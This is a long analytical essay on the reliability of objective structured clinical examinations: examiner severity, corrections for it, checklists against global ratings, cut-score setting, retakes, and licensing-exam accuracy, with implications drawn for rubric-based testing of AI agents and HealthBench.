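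All these counts are for ranking candidates. Judging them against a pass mark takes more stations, because differences in station difficulty then also count as error. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* (Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 studies from dental schools, including one that needed about 12 stations to rank students and 17 to pass or fail them. The gap is wider in the Korean data, where the dependability coefficient, which counts differences in difficulty as error, was only 0.56 to 0.59. Park and colleagues project that even ten cases with 30 items each would leave it at 0.70 or below.

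## Clinical examiners: severity, agreement, and checklists against overall judgment

Candidates can miss a fixed pass mark because they had hard stations or severe examiners. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe an early case from the examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. "Examiner X" had seen 367 candidates, working with ten different colleagues, and 46.3% of those candidates passed, compared with 66.0% of all the others.

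Severity can also distort the ranking when candidates meet different examiners, as they do in most large examinations. In Heidelberg, for example, 300 medical students each went through four stations in parallel circuits, with 32 older students as examiners. Möltner, Lehmann and colleagues (2020), in *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, calculated a G of 0.647 and a dependability coefficient of 0.525. Because these students met different examiners, severity should count as error even in G, which lowers G to about 0.61.

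### How much of a mark comes from the examiner

The physicians' examination (PACES) is unusually well designed for measuring examiner severity. Each candidate goes through five 20-minute stations, which yield seven assessments. Two examiners at each station watch the same encounter and mark it without conferring, so if one regularly gives lower marks than the other, the difference can't be due to the patient, the task or the candidate. Each candidate receives 14 marks from ten examiners, each from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass), and needs 41 of the possible 56 to pass.

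McManus and colleagues analysed nine sittings between 2001 and 2004, with 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners. On the scale of their statistical model, the standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for stations. Squaring these gives the variances. Candidates account for 87% of the total, examiners for 12% and stations for 1%.

The 12% is a share of the variation from three consistent effects only. It leaves out case specificity, examiners' reactions to particular candidates, and luck. Later papers repeat it as though it were a share of all the variation in marks. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (2020) sets it beside a 2008 examination of communication skills, in which examiners accounted for 44% of the variation and students for only 10.3%. Near the middle of the PACES scale, one unit on the model's scale is worth about two-thirds of a mark,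 so severity has a standard deviation of about 0.2 marks and accounts for roughly 6% of the variance in single marks.

Much of the difference in severity also cancels out across ten examiners, and *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* (2013) gives this as a reason why severity had a small effect on results. By the same rough conversion, which examiners a candidate happens to get typically changes the total by about one mark out of 56. When McManus and colleagues corrected every total for severity and station difficulty, 4.1% of results changed: 263 candidates who had failed would have passed, and 156 who had passed would have failed. A borderline candidate's total had a standard error of about three marks, so severity was a fairly small part of the uncertainty.

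Most examiners were between strict and lenient, rather than in two distinct groups. Severity did not differ significantly by examiners' age or sex. It was also fairly stable over time. For examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates, severity estimates from two separate periods correlated at 0.60.

Examiners may affect scores more in other examinations, although small studies easily overstate their effect. Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017), in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, tested 15 osteopathy students in Australia with five examiners. Differences in examiner severity accounted for 18% of the variance in scores, candidate-by-examiner effects for 21%, and differences between students for less than 10%. However, each examiner marked only one case, and Vaughan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of examiners from those of cases.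 If an examiner's marks were low overall, the examiner may have been severe or the case hard. If one student's mark was unusually low, the student may have been weak on that case or the examiner may have disliked the student.

Identical checklists do not remove the problem either. *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* (2017) describes knee and shoulder stations that five medical schools ran with the same checklists. At each school, a reference examiner marked alongside the local one. The local examiners gave higher marks for knowledge and technique, and agreement between local and reference marks was weak.

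### Correcting marks for severity

McManus and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, an extension of a model that Georg Rasch developed for test questions. For each step up the marking scale, it assumes that

log(chance of mark k / chance of mark k − 1) = candidate's ability − station's difficulty − examiner's severity − height of step k

All the terms on the right-hand side are measured in the same units. Take a candidate with an ability of 0 at a station of average difficulty. The step from fail to pass in PACES has a height of 0, so with an average examiner this candidate is as likely to pass as fail. With an examiner one standard deviation stricter, the right-hand side is −0.33 and the odds of passing fall to 0.72, or about 42 passes for every 58 fails.

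The abilities and severities are unknown at first, so software searches for the values that make the recorded marks most probable. An examiner who keeps giving lower marks than colleagues for the same performances gets a high severity estimate, and the candidates who met that examiner get higher ability estimates than their raw marks suggest. The software then calculates the total each candidate could expect from average examiners at average stations. Testers apply the pass mark to this adjusted score instead of the raw one.

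The correction adjusts only for an examiner's steady tendency to mark high or low. The model has no term for an examiner who favours particular candidates, so it can't remove the candidate-by-rater effect that limits how reliable a single judge can be. The correction also needs a lot of data on each examiner. The standard error of an examiner's severity was about 0.19 after 50 candidates, more than half the standard deviation among examiners, and 0.07 after 400.

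The examiners must also form a connected network. If A has marked with B, and B with C, the model can compare A with C through B, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. If the examiners at a second centre have never marked with anyone from the first, low marks there could mean strict examiners or weak candidates, and no calculation can separate the two explanations. A single examiner who works at both centres would connect the groups, but a comparison that depends on one person is fragile.

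PACES had enough travelling examiners to connect everyone, but only over several sittings. McManus and colleagues tested three sets of three sittings, and each set was connected. The last two sittings alone split into 19 separate groups. The colleges therefore could not correct the marks from a single sitting using only those marks.

### Using videos to link groups of examiners

In most OSCEs, each station has one examiner, and examiners in different circuits mark different students. In *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) used video to give examiners some students in common. They filmed six students at all 12 stations of an examination at Keele University, then asked each examiner to mark four recordings from their own station as well as the live students. Of the 96 examiners, 73 did so. The shared recordings linked eight otherwise separate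 groups of examiners.

The most lenient group would have given a student an average of 20.5 points out of 27, and the strictest would have given the same student 18.6. The gap is larger than the standard deviation of the students' own scores, which was 1.43. All the examiners had done training that included marking practice videos.

The number of results the correction changed depended on the cut score, because a correction only matters to students whose marks are near the cut score. At a cut score of 16.0, where nobody failed on raw marks, it changed one of 113 results. At 18.7 it changed 18, or 15.9%. The median share of results changed was 5.3% across all the cut scores Yeates and colleagues tried.

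*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison at two hospitals, with almost the same gap between the strictest and most lenient examiner groups, 6.9% of the scale. The two hospitals hardly differed on average. Correcting the scores moved 26.9% of the students up or down the ranking by at least a tenth of the class, but changed only one student's pass-or-fail result.

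These figures are counts of changed results, and some of the changes may have made the results less accurate. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, tested this by simulating students with known true scores, adding severity and random error in the amounts seen at Keele, and checking whether correction brought the scores closer to the truth. With 12 stations, four videos per examiner and no systematic difference between schools, correction increased the average error by 2%, and only 49% of students got a more accurate score. When the schools' standards differed by 20% of the scale, correction removed 71% of the error and improved the scores of 92% of students.

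This is probably because the severity estimates contain errors of their own, so correcting for a small difference can add more error than it removes. Yeates and McCray advise keeping the original scores when sites differ by 5 to 10% of the scale, and considering adjusted scores only when the difference is larger. At Keele, the two most extreme of the eight groups differed by about 7%, so by this standard the school should probably have left its marks alone.

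Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, looked at how many videos the method needs. They removed recordings from the Keele data and recalculated each student's correction. Corrections based on three videos per examiner had a median correlation of 0.93 with those based on all four. The median was 0.85 with two videos and 0.52 with one.

The higher figures are inflated because the three videos are among the four. Comparing corrections from two videos with corrections from the other two is a better check, and these correlated at only 0.41 to 0.62. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the middle value, 0.58, gives a reliability of about 0.73 for corrections based on all four videos. That may be enough to spot an unusually strict group, but it is a weak basis for overturning one student's result.

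### Checklists and overall ratings

The evidence is mixed on whether checklists keep an examiner's personality from affecting the marks, and checklists have problems of their own.

*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) reports a small, fully crossed trial. Twelve students were filmed at four stations: haltering a cow, bandaging a horse, suturing skin, and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. Six raters with OSCE experience and six newcomers marked every recording, first on a yes/no checklist and then on a rating scale. The scale had six to eight broad qualities, such as economy of time and motion, each marked from 1 to 5, so it was a little more structured than a single global rating.

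We can use the published variance components to separate agreement from reliability. The first row below shows the expected correlation between two raters who mark the same students at one station. The second shows how reliably one such mark reflects a student's skill at stations in general.

| | Checklist, experienced | Rating scale, experienced | Checklist, newcomers | Rating scale, newcomers |
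|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at one station | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Reliability across stations | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Among the newcomers, agreement was the same for the checklist and the rating scale, but the rating scale was more than twice as reliable across stations. Among the experienced raters, the rating scale had both higher agreement and higher reliability across stations. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated pediatric emergencies, also found no real difference in agreement, which was above 0.9 for both formats.

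Part of the rating scale's advantage may not be real. The same raters watched each student at all four stations, so a good impression at the first could have raised the ratings at the others. The raters had also just filled in the checklist, which may have made their ratings more careful. Read and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Cunnington in which separate raters used the two formats on the same performance, and the overall ratings were still at least as reliable as the checklist scores.

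An examination at the medical school in Nancy, France, avoids the first problem because each station had different examiners. *Applying generalized theory to optimize the quality* (2025) analyses the marks of 73 students at three stations. At each station, two examiners independently gave each student three scores, one from a checklist of clinical tasks, one for generic skills such as verbal expression, and one global rating.

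| Share of variance | Clinical checklist | Generic skills | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 12.0% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Examiner | 14.4% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Station | 22.9% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| Interactions and residual | 50.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Published coefficient | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Recalculated coefficient, at most | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The published coefficients are too high because the calculation divides the residual by 5,256, the product of 73 students, 3 stations and 24 examiners. Each student received only six marks of each kind, so the residual should be divided by six at most. The last row shows the coefficients with the residual and the examiner component each divided by six. The checklist is still the least reliable of the three scores, but the differences are smaller, and none of the scores is reliable enough for a high-stakes decision.

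In Nancy, examiners' severity affected the checklist more than the global rating, but this effect may also include differences between groups of students, since the analysis could not separate examiners from circuits. Among the experienced raters in the veterinary trial, severity affected the rating scale more, accounting for 15.6% of the variance compared with 3.9% for the checklist. It therefore isn't clear which format better limits the effect of severity.

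The checklist and rating scale differ more clearly in how much station difficulty affects marks. In the veterinary trial, station difficulty accounted for 42% of the variance in the experienced raters' checklist marks, against 10% for the rating scale. This difference matters when candidates face a fixed pass mark. With eight stations and a different experienced rater at each, the variance components imply a dependability coefficient of 0.52 for the checklist and 0.73 for the rating scale.

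Checklists can also under-reward experts and over-reward less skilled students, which are both problems of validity. Read and colleagues cite research in which more advanced trainees skipped steps and reached the answer sooner, which loses them marks on a list that credits every step. A student who fumbles each stitch several times before getting it right can earn the same marks as one who works quickly and cleanly.

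Data from an emergency care course offer some evidence that checklists and global ratings measure different things. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores for 144 candidates correlated at only 0.19 with global ratings. The global ratings correlated modestly with a separate knowledge test (0.27), while the checklist scores' correlation with that test was smaller (0.14) and not statistically significant.

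Agent benchmarks mostly use the yes/no format. Benchmark designers could easily add an overall rating from the same raters and check whether it is more consistent across scenarios than the yes/no scores. That rating should not replace criteria for things an agent must never do, since raters could give a good overall rating to an agent that committed a single dangerous act.

### One examiner at each station, or two?

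Suppose a school has E examiners, each working at one station. It can put two at each of E/2 stations or one at each of E stations. The error in a student's final score is then as follows, using the notation of the first section:

- two per station: 2 × V(cs)/E + [V(cr) + V(e)]/E
- one per station: V(cs)/E + [V(cr) + V(e)]/E

Each student receives E marks whether examiners work alone or in pairs, so the marking error is the same. The candidate-by-station error is twice as large with pairs, because there are half as many stations. Candidates always vary from station to station, so one examiner per station is better. The case is even stronger for pass/fail decisions, because doubling the stations also halves the error from station difficulty.

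The veterinary components show the size of the gain. Every plan in the table gives each student eight marks. The first two columns assume different examiners at every station. The last two are Read and colleagues' own projections, which assume the same examiners mark at every station.

| | Different examiners: two at 4 stations | Different examiners: one at 8 stations | Same two examiners at 4 stations | Same examiner at 8 stations |
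|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, experienced | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Rating scale, experienced | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Checklist, newcomers | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Rating scale, newcomers | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

In every row, when each station has different examiners, using one per station is more reliable than using two at half as many stations. When the same examiners follow the student around, two are marginally more reliable than one in the top row, even though the student sees half as many stations. The cause is the candidate-by-rater effect behind the single-judge ceiling. The advice to use one examiner per station therefore assumes a new examiner at each station, and it doesn't automatically apply to a single AI judge that marks every scenario.

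McManus and colleagues raise two objections to using single examiners. Examiners may mark more carefully when a colleague is marking the same performance. If so, the formula underestimates the error of an examiner marking alone. Without double marking, nobody can measure examiners' severity, so it could grow unnoticed.

A school can meet the second objection with one examiner at each station if several of the examiners also mark the same small set of recordings, as at Keele. Testers of agents can do this more easily, because a run already leaves a record that any number of raters can mark.

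Extra stations also require more time, rooms and actors. If a school can't add any, a second examiner is still worthwhile. For the experienced raters' checklist scores at eight stations, adding one would raise G from 0.72 to 0.80.

### What training changes

Yeates and McCray note that neither training examiners nor redesigning mark sheets has greatly reduced the differences between examiners. In Nancy, examiners had to complete training on the checklists and scales, and practised on filmed performances at two levels, yet examiner severity still accounted for 14.4% of the variance in checklist marks. There was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the figure would have been higher without training.

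The newcomers were less reliable because their marks for a student varied more from station to station than the experienced raters' marks did, especially on the checklist. The first table shows that they agreed with one another about as well as the experienced raters did. Read and colleagues attribute the newcomers' lower reliability to their lack of training. Experience may have helped raters recognise skills that carry over between tasks, but the two groups also came from different schools, so the trial can't isolate the effect of training.

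Examiners can learn more from feedback if the correct mark is known in advance. Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, trained 12 students to give a set performance at a surgical station. A school can use such students to check how examiners mark that performance during a real OSCE, and then train the examiners accordingly.

Telling strict examiners to relax may backfire if the school corrects marks statistically. The correction works only if an examiner's past severity predicts their present severity, which it no longer does once the examiner tries to compensate. McManus and colleagues therefore recommend that examiners keep marking as they always have. They also suggest pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one, which would balance the marks without statistical correction.

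## Pass/fail decisions in licensing examinations

The choice of stations and examiners leaves some error in every candidate's score. G measures that error relative to the spread of scores, which is the relevant comparison for ranking candidates. A licensing body has to pass or fail each candidate, so the effect of an error depends on how far the candidate is from the cut score. A four-point error can fail someone who is one point above the cut score but not someone who is 20 points above it.

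### The standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between a candidate's observed score and their true score, meaning the score they would average over many equivalent tests. It follows from the standard deviation (SD) of the scores and their reliability:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

An examination with a standard deviation of 8 points and a reliability of 0.80, which meets the usual minimum, has a standard error of measurement of 8 × √0.20, or about 3.6 points. If errors are normally distributed, a candidate who deserves to pass, with a true score 3 points above the cut score, will score more than 3 points too low and fail about one time in five.

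A higher reliability coefficient wouldn't necessarily make this candidate less likely to fail, because the coefficient also rises when candidates' scores vary more. If the standard deviation were 16 and the standard error of measurement stayed the same, the coefficient would be 0.95, but this candidate would still fail one time in five.

The standard error of measurement can also vary along the score scale. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a chapter in a standard handbook of educational testing, therefore recommends looking particularly at the error around the cut score.

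### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when a candidate passes with a true score below the cut score, and a false fail occurs when a candidate fails with a true score at or above it. Classification accuracy is the share of candidates whose result matches the side of the cut score on which their true score falls. Classification consistency is the share who would get the same result on two equivalent examinations. Consistency is usually lower than accuracy because luck affects both of the results being compared.

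Nobody can observe a true score, and few candidates take an examination twice in quick succession. Testers therefore estimate both figures from one sitting, usually with a method from Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find how many right/wrong questions would make a test as reliable as this one. With M for the average score and r for the reliability, this effective length is [(M − lowest possible score) × (highest possible score − M) − r × SD²] / [SD² × (1 − r)].
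2. Estimate how true scores are distributed by fitting a flexible curve to the observed scores.
3. For each true score, use the binomial distribution, the same mathematics as for coin tosses, to work out how often a candidate would land on either side of the cut score.
4. Add up the results over all true scores. For consistency, assume two sittings whose errors are independent.

A later version, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (1995), reports that the estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases.

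The Medical Council of Canada has published such estimates for two OSCEs. Doctors took the Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examination (MCCQE) Part II near the end of their first year of postgraduate training or later. The NAC Examination helps residency programmes choose among graduates of foreign medical schools. Both have 10 scored stations, with one examiner at each. The first two columns of figures below come from the Council's *MCCQE Part II Annual Technical Report 2019* and *NAC Examination Annual Technical Report 2025*. The other columns are calculated from the published pass rates and error rates, and are approximate because the Council rounds the error rates to whole percentages.

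| Sitting | Reliability | Accuracy | Accuracy if everyone passed | Share of below-standard candidates who passed | Share of fails that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCCQE Part II, May 2019 | 0.67 | 88% | 78% | 18% | 31% |
| MCCQE Part II, October 2019 | 0.63 | 90% | 84% | 19% | 35% |
| NAC, May 2025 | 0.65 | 86% | 80% | 25% | 37% |
| NAC, September 2025, form 2 | 0.66 | 91% | 90% | 30% | 46% |
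| NAC, September 2025, form 3 | 0.70 | 89% | 86% | 28% | 41% |

The October 2019 sitting was less reliable than the one in May, but its pass/fail decisions were more accurate. More of the October candidates were clearly above the cut score, where measurement errors are less likely to change the result. The accuracy of decisions therefore depends partly on which candidates take the exam.

Form 2 of the NAC has the highest accuracy in the table, at 91%, but the Council could have reached about 90% by passing everyone. The examination was still useful, since it stopped about 70% of the candidates who were below standard. However, of every hundred candidates, it also failed about six who were competent. Accuracy counts a false pass and a false fail as equally bad, which few licensing bodies would accept.

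Margolis and colleagues say that "90% or 95% confidence" in pass/fail decisions is easier for the public to understand than a standard error of measurement. That is probably true, but to interpret that figure, the public would also need to know how many candidates were below standard. Raw agreement between raters has the same weakness when failures are rare.

The estimates are also hard to make with few candidates. Margolis and colleagues say neither old nor new methods work satisfactorily for small programmes. As a stopgap, they suggest checking that the examination tests each important skill often enough. A certificate for AI agents would probably be a small programme too. ShellBench compared only twelve models, far too few to estimate a distribution of true scores.

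### How examiners set the cut score

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) uses an OSCE called PLAB 2 to examine doctors who qualified abroad. Each station has one examiner, who gives up to four marks in each of three areas: gathering data, managing the patient's care and interpersonal skills. The examiner also gives an overall grade of unsatisfactory, borderline, satisfactory or good. This grade doesn't count towards the candidate's score. The GMC uses it only to set the cut score, by a method called borderline regression.

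According to the General Medical Council's *Understanding your results* and Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, the steps are:

1. Code the grades as numbers, with unsatisfactory as 0, borderline as 1, and so on.
2. For each station, plot every candidate's marks out of 12 against their grade, and fit a straight line.
3. Read off the marks that the line predicts for a borderline candidate. The GMC reads the line at 1.2, just above borderline.
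4. Add up the cut scores of all the stations.
5. Add one SEM to make false passes less likely.

Suppose the line at one station predicts 3.4 marks for an unsatisfactory performance and two more for each higher grade. The station's cut score is set 1.2 grades above unsatisfactory, at 3.4 + 1.2 × 2, or 5.8 marks. If all 16 stations had this cut score, the total would be about 93 marks out of 192. Adding one SEM, about 8 marks, would give a pass mark of 101.

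The examiners' grades and the marks come from the same performances, so the cut score falls when a station is hard. A fixed threshold, such as the 60% of points that AgencyBench requires, doesn't adjust for difficulty.

The method only partly corrects for examiner severity. If an examiner gives low marks but ordinary grades, the regression line and the cut score both drop. But if the examiner is equally strict with marks and grades, candidates move down the line and the cut score doesn't change, so more of them fail.

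Cut scores can also be unstable when few candidates take a station, because one or two unusual grades can shift the cut score. Swanson (2018), in *Report of Analyses of PLAB Part 2 to the General Medical Council*, studied 82 test dates with an average of 33 candidates each. When the GMC used a station on several dates, the station's cut score typically stayed between 40% and 55% of the marks, but outliers often ranged from 35% to 65%.

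The choice of method may matter more than any of this. When the GMC brought in borderline regression as part of a new format, the pass rate rose from 67.7% to 79.9%. Swanson found no change in the candidates that would explain the rise, and thought the new way of setting the standard was the likeliest cause. He recommended several ways of making the examination harder to pass, including a larger safety margin. The GMC was calculating the SEM separately for each date, which left out differences in station difficulty and examiner severity, so the margin was too small. (Swanson's own estimate was 4.03% of the marks. He converts this to 8.07 marks out of 216, but it should be 8.7.)

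The Medical Council of Canada sets its standard less often. For MCCQE Part II, a panel of 20 physicians reviewed the October 2018 examination and set a pass mark of 138 on a scale from 50 to 250. The Council then applied that standard to later examinations by reusing three stations and adjusting scores for differences in difficulty. This keeps the standard steady unless candidates have heard about the reused stations. If they have, they will seem more capable than they are, and the adjustment will overestimate the difficulty of the new stations.

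### Requiring a minimum number of stations

Many schools also require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations. *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (Homer and Russell, 2021) says the usual reason is to limit how far good performance at some stations can make up for poor performance at others. ShellBench's all-or-nothing rule applies an extreme version of this idea to the criteria within a task.

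The number of stations passed is a less reliable measure than the total score. Swanson's reliability coefficients for 18 stations were 0.64 for stations passed and 0.77 for the total score. Reducing each station to a pass or fail discards information about how far the candidate scored above or below the pass mark. The standard error of measurement was about two stations, so a candidate who passed 10 could easily have passed 12 with a different set of stations. Based on Swanson's variance components, the examination would need about 41 stations for the number passed to reach a reliability of 0.80.

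Swanson still considered the rule reasonable as a second hurdle because it protects the public. A second hurdle can only reduce false passes, but it also adds false fails.

Until 2024, the GMC required candidates to pass a fixed number of stations, most recently 10 out of 16. It now calculates the number for each examination. It plots the number of stations each candidate passed against their total score, fits a line, reads off the number at the overall pass mark, and rounds up. Homer compared the two rules on 549 examinations with 32,234 candidates:

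| | Fixed rule | Calculated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed overall | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Reached the pass mark but passed too few stations | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Passed enough stations but missed the pass mark | 3.0% | 5.6% |

For examinations with all 16 stations, the calculated minimum was nine in 51% of cases, ten in 48% and 11 in the rest. The change of rule reversed the results of 1,529 candidates, all but seven of them from fail to pass.

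Homer concludes that the new rule works well and is easier to defend. The argument that the minimum should change with the difficulty of the stations is sound. But the comparison can't show whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows which of the 1,522 extra passes were deserved. Rounding also has a large effect. The average minimum before rounding was 9.02 stations, so examinations of almost identical difficulty could require nine stations or ten.

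### Retakes

Most licensing bodies let candidates who fail try again. Margolis and colleagues warn that this increases false passes, since a weak candidate gets several chances to pass by luck. If a weak candidate has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The next table uses the SEM of 3.6 points from the earlier example. It assumes that candidates don't improve between attempts and keep trying until they pass or have failed four times.

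| True score, relative to the standard | One attempt | Four attempts | One attempt, pass mark raised by one SEM | Four attempts, pass mark raised by one SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points below | 5% | 17% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 3 points below | 20% | 59% | 3% | 13% |
| At the standard | 50% | 94% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 points above | 80% | over 99% | 44% | 90% |
| 6 points above | 95% | over 99% | 75% | over 99% |

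Raising the pass mark by one standard error of measurement is harsh if candidates have only one attempt, because more than half of those 3 points above the standard would fail. It works rather well if they have four attempts. Compared with one attempt at the ordinary mark, candidates 3 points below the standard are then less likely to pass, and those 3 points above are more likely to pass.

A General Medical Council review recommended keeping the extra SEM for this reason. It mentions familiarity with the examination as well as luck, and familiarity would make retakes riskier than the table suggests.

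Many candidates pass on a later attempt. In the new PLAB 2, the pass rate was 81.6% on the first attempt, 75.3% on the second, 69.2% on the third and 56.6% after that. Of the Canadian-trained doctors who retook MCCQE Part II in 2019, 84.9% passed. Some had presumably learned more between attempts. But if about a third of fails are false, as the Canadian estimates suggest, many would have passed the second time without learning anything more.

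Licensing bodies can also average the scores from all attempts, or raise the pass mark for later ones. Margolis and colleagues caution that a higher pass mark for repeat candidates might lead to legal challenges over equal treatment. Repeat attempts would be a bigger problem for someone certifying agents, because a developer can resubmit an agent with trivial changes many times in one day.

### Two-stage testing

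A two-stage examination gives extra stations only to candidates whose first result is in doubt. Everyone takes the first set, and those who score clearly above the cut score pass. The others take a second set, and the examiners base the decision on all the stations together.

The two-stage plan differs from a retake because the first result still counts. Bad luck on the first set can cancel out on the second, but a weak candidate doesn't get a completely fresh chance. The table below compares the options for the same example, assuming the average candidate scores 10 points above the cut score. In the two-stage plan, anyone who scores less than one SEM above the cut score takes a second set of equal length.

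| Plan | Candidate 3 points below passes | Candidate 3 points above fails | Extra testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting | 20% | 20% | None |
| One retake for those who fail | 36% | 4% | 11% |
| Two stages | 13% | 11% | 21% |
| Twice as many stations for everyone | 12% | 12% | 100% |

The two-stage plan is almost as accurate as doubling the examination for everyone, but needs only about a fifth of the extra testing. It would need more if more candidates were near the cut score. For a medical school, the main difficulty is booking actors and examiners for a second round without knowing how many candidates will need it. That shouldn't be much of an obstacle in testing agents.

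### The record of three national examinations

The US equivalent of these examinations was Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). It had 12 stations, a few of them unscored.

| Examination | Scored stations | Reliability | Decision accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 CS | Fewer than 12 | Not given in the closing announcements | Not given in the closing announcements | Ended in 2021 |
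| MCCQE Part II, 2019 | 10 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.88 to 0.90 | Ended in 2021 |
| PLAB 2, before the 2016 change | 14 | 0.61 | Not given by Swanson | Replaced |
| PLAB 2, 2016–2017 | 18 | 0.77 | Not given by Swanson | Shortened |
| PLAB 2, 2025 | 16 | 0.71 | Not given by the external examiners | In use |

None of the coefficients reaches 0.80, the level that the Medical Council of Canada calls desirable for an OSCE. The Council says this is hard to achieve with the limited number of stations in an OSCE. By the Spearman-Brown formula, MCCQE Part II would have needed 20 to 24 scored stations to reach 0.80. PLAB 2 would need about 26 at its current reliability, although Swanson's earlier data imply only 22.

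Cope and Cullen, in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025*, call 0.71 acceptable for a high-stakes examination. Swanson was more cautious about a higher figure, 0.77. He judged it at least as good as those of other national clinical examinations he knew, but noted that a candidate who failed by 3% of the marks could have a true score from 11% below the pass mark to 5% above it.

Poor reliability is not among the official reasons for closing the two North American examinations. The organisations behind Step 2 CS suspended it in March 2020 because of COVID-19, then spent months trying to build an "appreciably better" online version. USMLE (2021) announced in January 2021 that it had given up on that version. In a podcast from USMLE (2021), two officials explained that the work had run into problems with internet connections, supervision and equal access. They also mentioned long-standing complaints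 about the fee and travel to the few test cities. One of them, David Johnson, said no single factor decided the matter. *Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE* (2021) also cites changes in medical education and practice.

Canada launched an online version of MCCQE Part II. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that technical problems on one day in spring 2021 prevented at least half of the candidates from finishing. The Medical Council of Canada stopped the sittings on 31 May and ended the examination permanently in June. Under the new rules, doctors can earn the same qualification with a medical degree, a pass in Part I and at least a year of postgraduate training, according to the Council's *The MCC ceases delivery of the MCCQE Part II* (2021).

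These accounts come from the organisations that ran the examinations, which had little reason to criticise their own measurements. Even so, the closures suggest more strongly that clinical examinations are expensive and hard to run than that their scores were worthless. The Council still runs the NAC Examination, which has the same number of scored stations and about the same reliability.

### Do the scores predict how doctors practise?

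Classification accuracy compares a candidate's result on one examination with their average over many equivalent examinations. A doctor who deserves to pass by that measure could still treat patients badly.

The ideal evidence for pass/fail decisions would show that people who pass go on to practise competently and that people who fail do not. Margolis and colleagues point out that this evidence is impossible to collect for a licensing examination, because people who fail never get a licence. Testers of AI agents are in a better position because they can give realistic work to agents that failed as well as to those that passed.

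Specialist certification in the US is usually voluntary, so researchers can compare doctors with and without it. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which heart-attack patients of certified doctors had 19% lower mortality. In Quebec, doctors' scores on licensing and certification examinations were related to their preventive care and disease management four to seven years later. However, much of this research concerns written tests, and certified doctors may differ from others in ways unrelated to the examination.

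The best evidence on clinical stations comes from *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007). The study followed 3,424 doctors who took an early form of MCCQE Part II between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had a 38% higher rate of complaints that the regulator upheld or otherwise retained after investigation. The score still predicted complaints after adjusting for written examination results, so the stations seem to have measured something that the written questions did not.

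In absolute terms, the difference was 1.17 complaints per 100 doctors per year, on top of a rate of roughly three. Two standard deviations is a wide gap, about the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles. Most doctors with low scores had no such complaint in a given year, so the score is a poor predictor of complaints against any one doctor. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of competence, because patients don't notice every mistake and some specialties attract more complaints than others. The study supports the claim that communication scores are informative about practice, but it doesn't show that the examination's cut score was set at the right level.

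## Human experts marking AI systems with rubrics

Doctors now mark AI systems with rubrics much like those that examiners use for medical students. The main source of marks from two or more doctors on the same piece of work is HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. Researchers at Google have also put AI systems through OSCE-style examinations, but only one rater marked each consultation.

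### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply, and a rater marks it. HealthBench therefore tests single answers rather than agents, but the marking works the same way. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and it has 48,562 different criteria.

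Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test, gives the example of a woman who needs insulin but is afraid of needles. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear, and loses 8 for inventing clinical information. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A reply that met all four positive criteria, worth 22 points in total, but also invented clinical information would score 14/22, or 64%.

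Doctors wrote most of the criteria to apply to only one conversation each. The other 34, called "consensus" criteria, apply to many conversations and cover behaviours that doctors agreed were important. The repeated marks cover only these 34, so they can't show how well doctors would agree on the rest.

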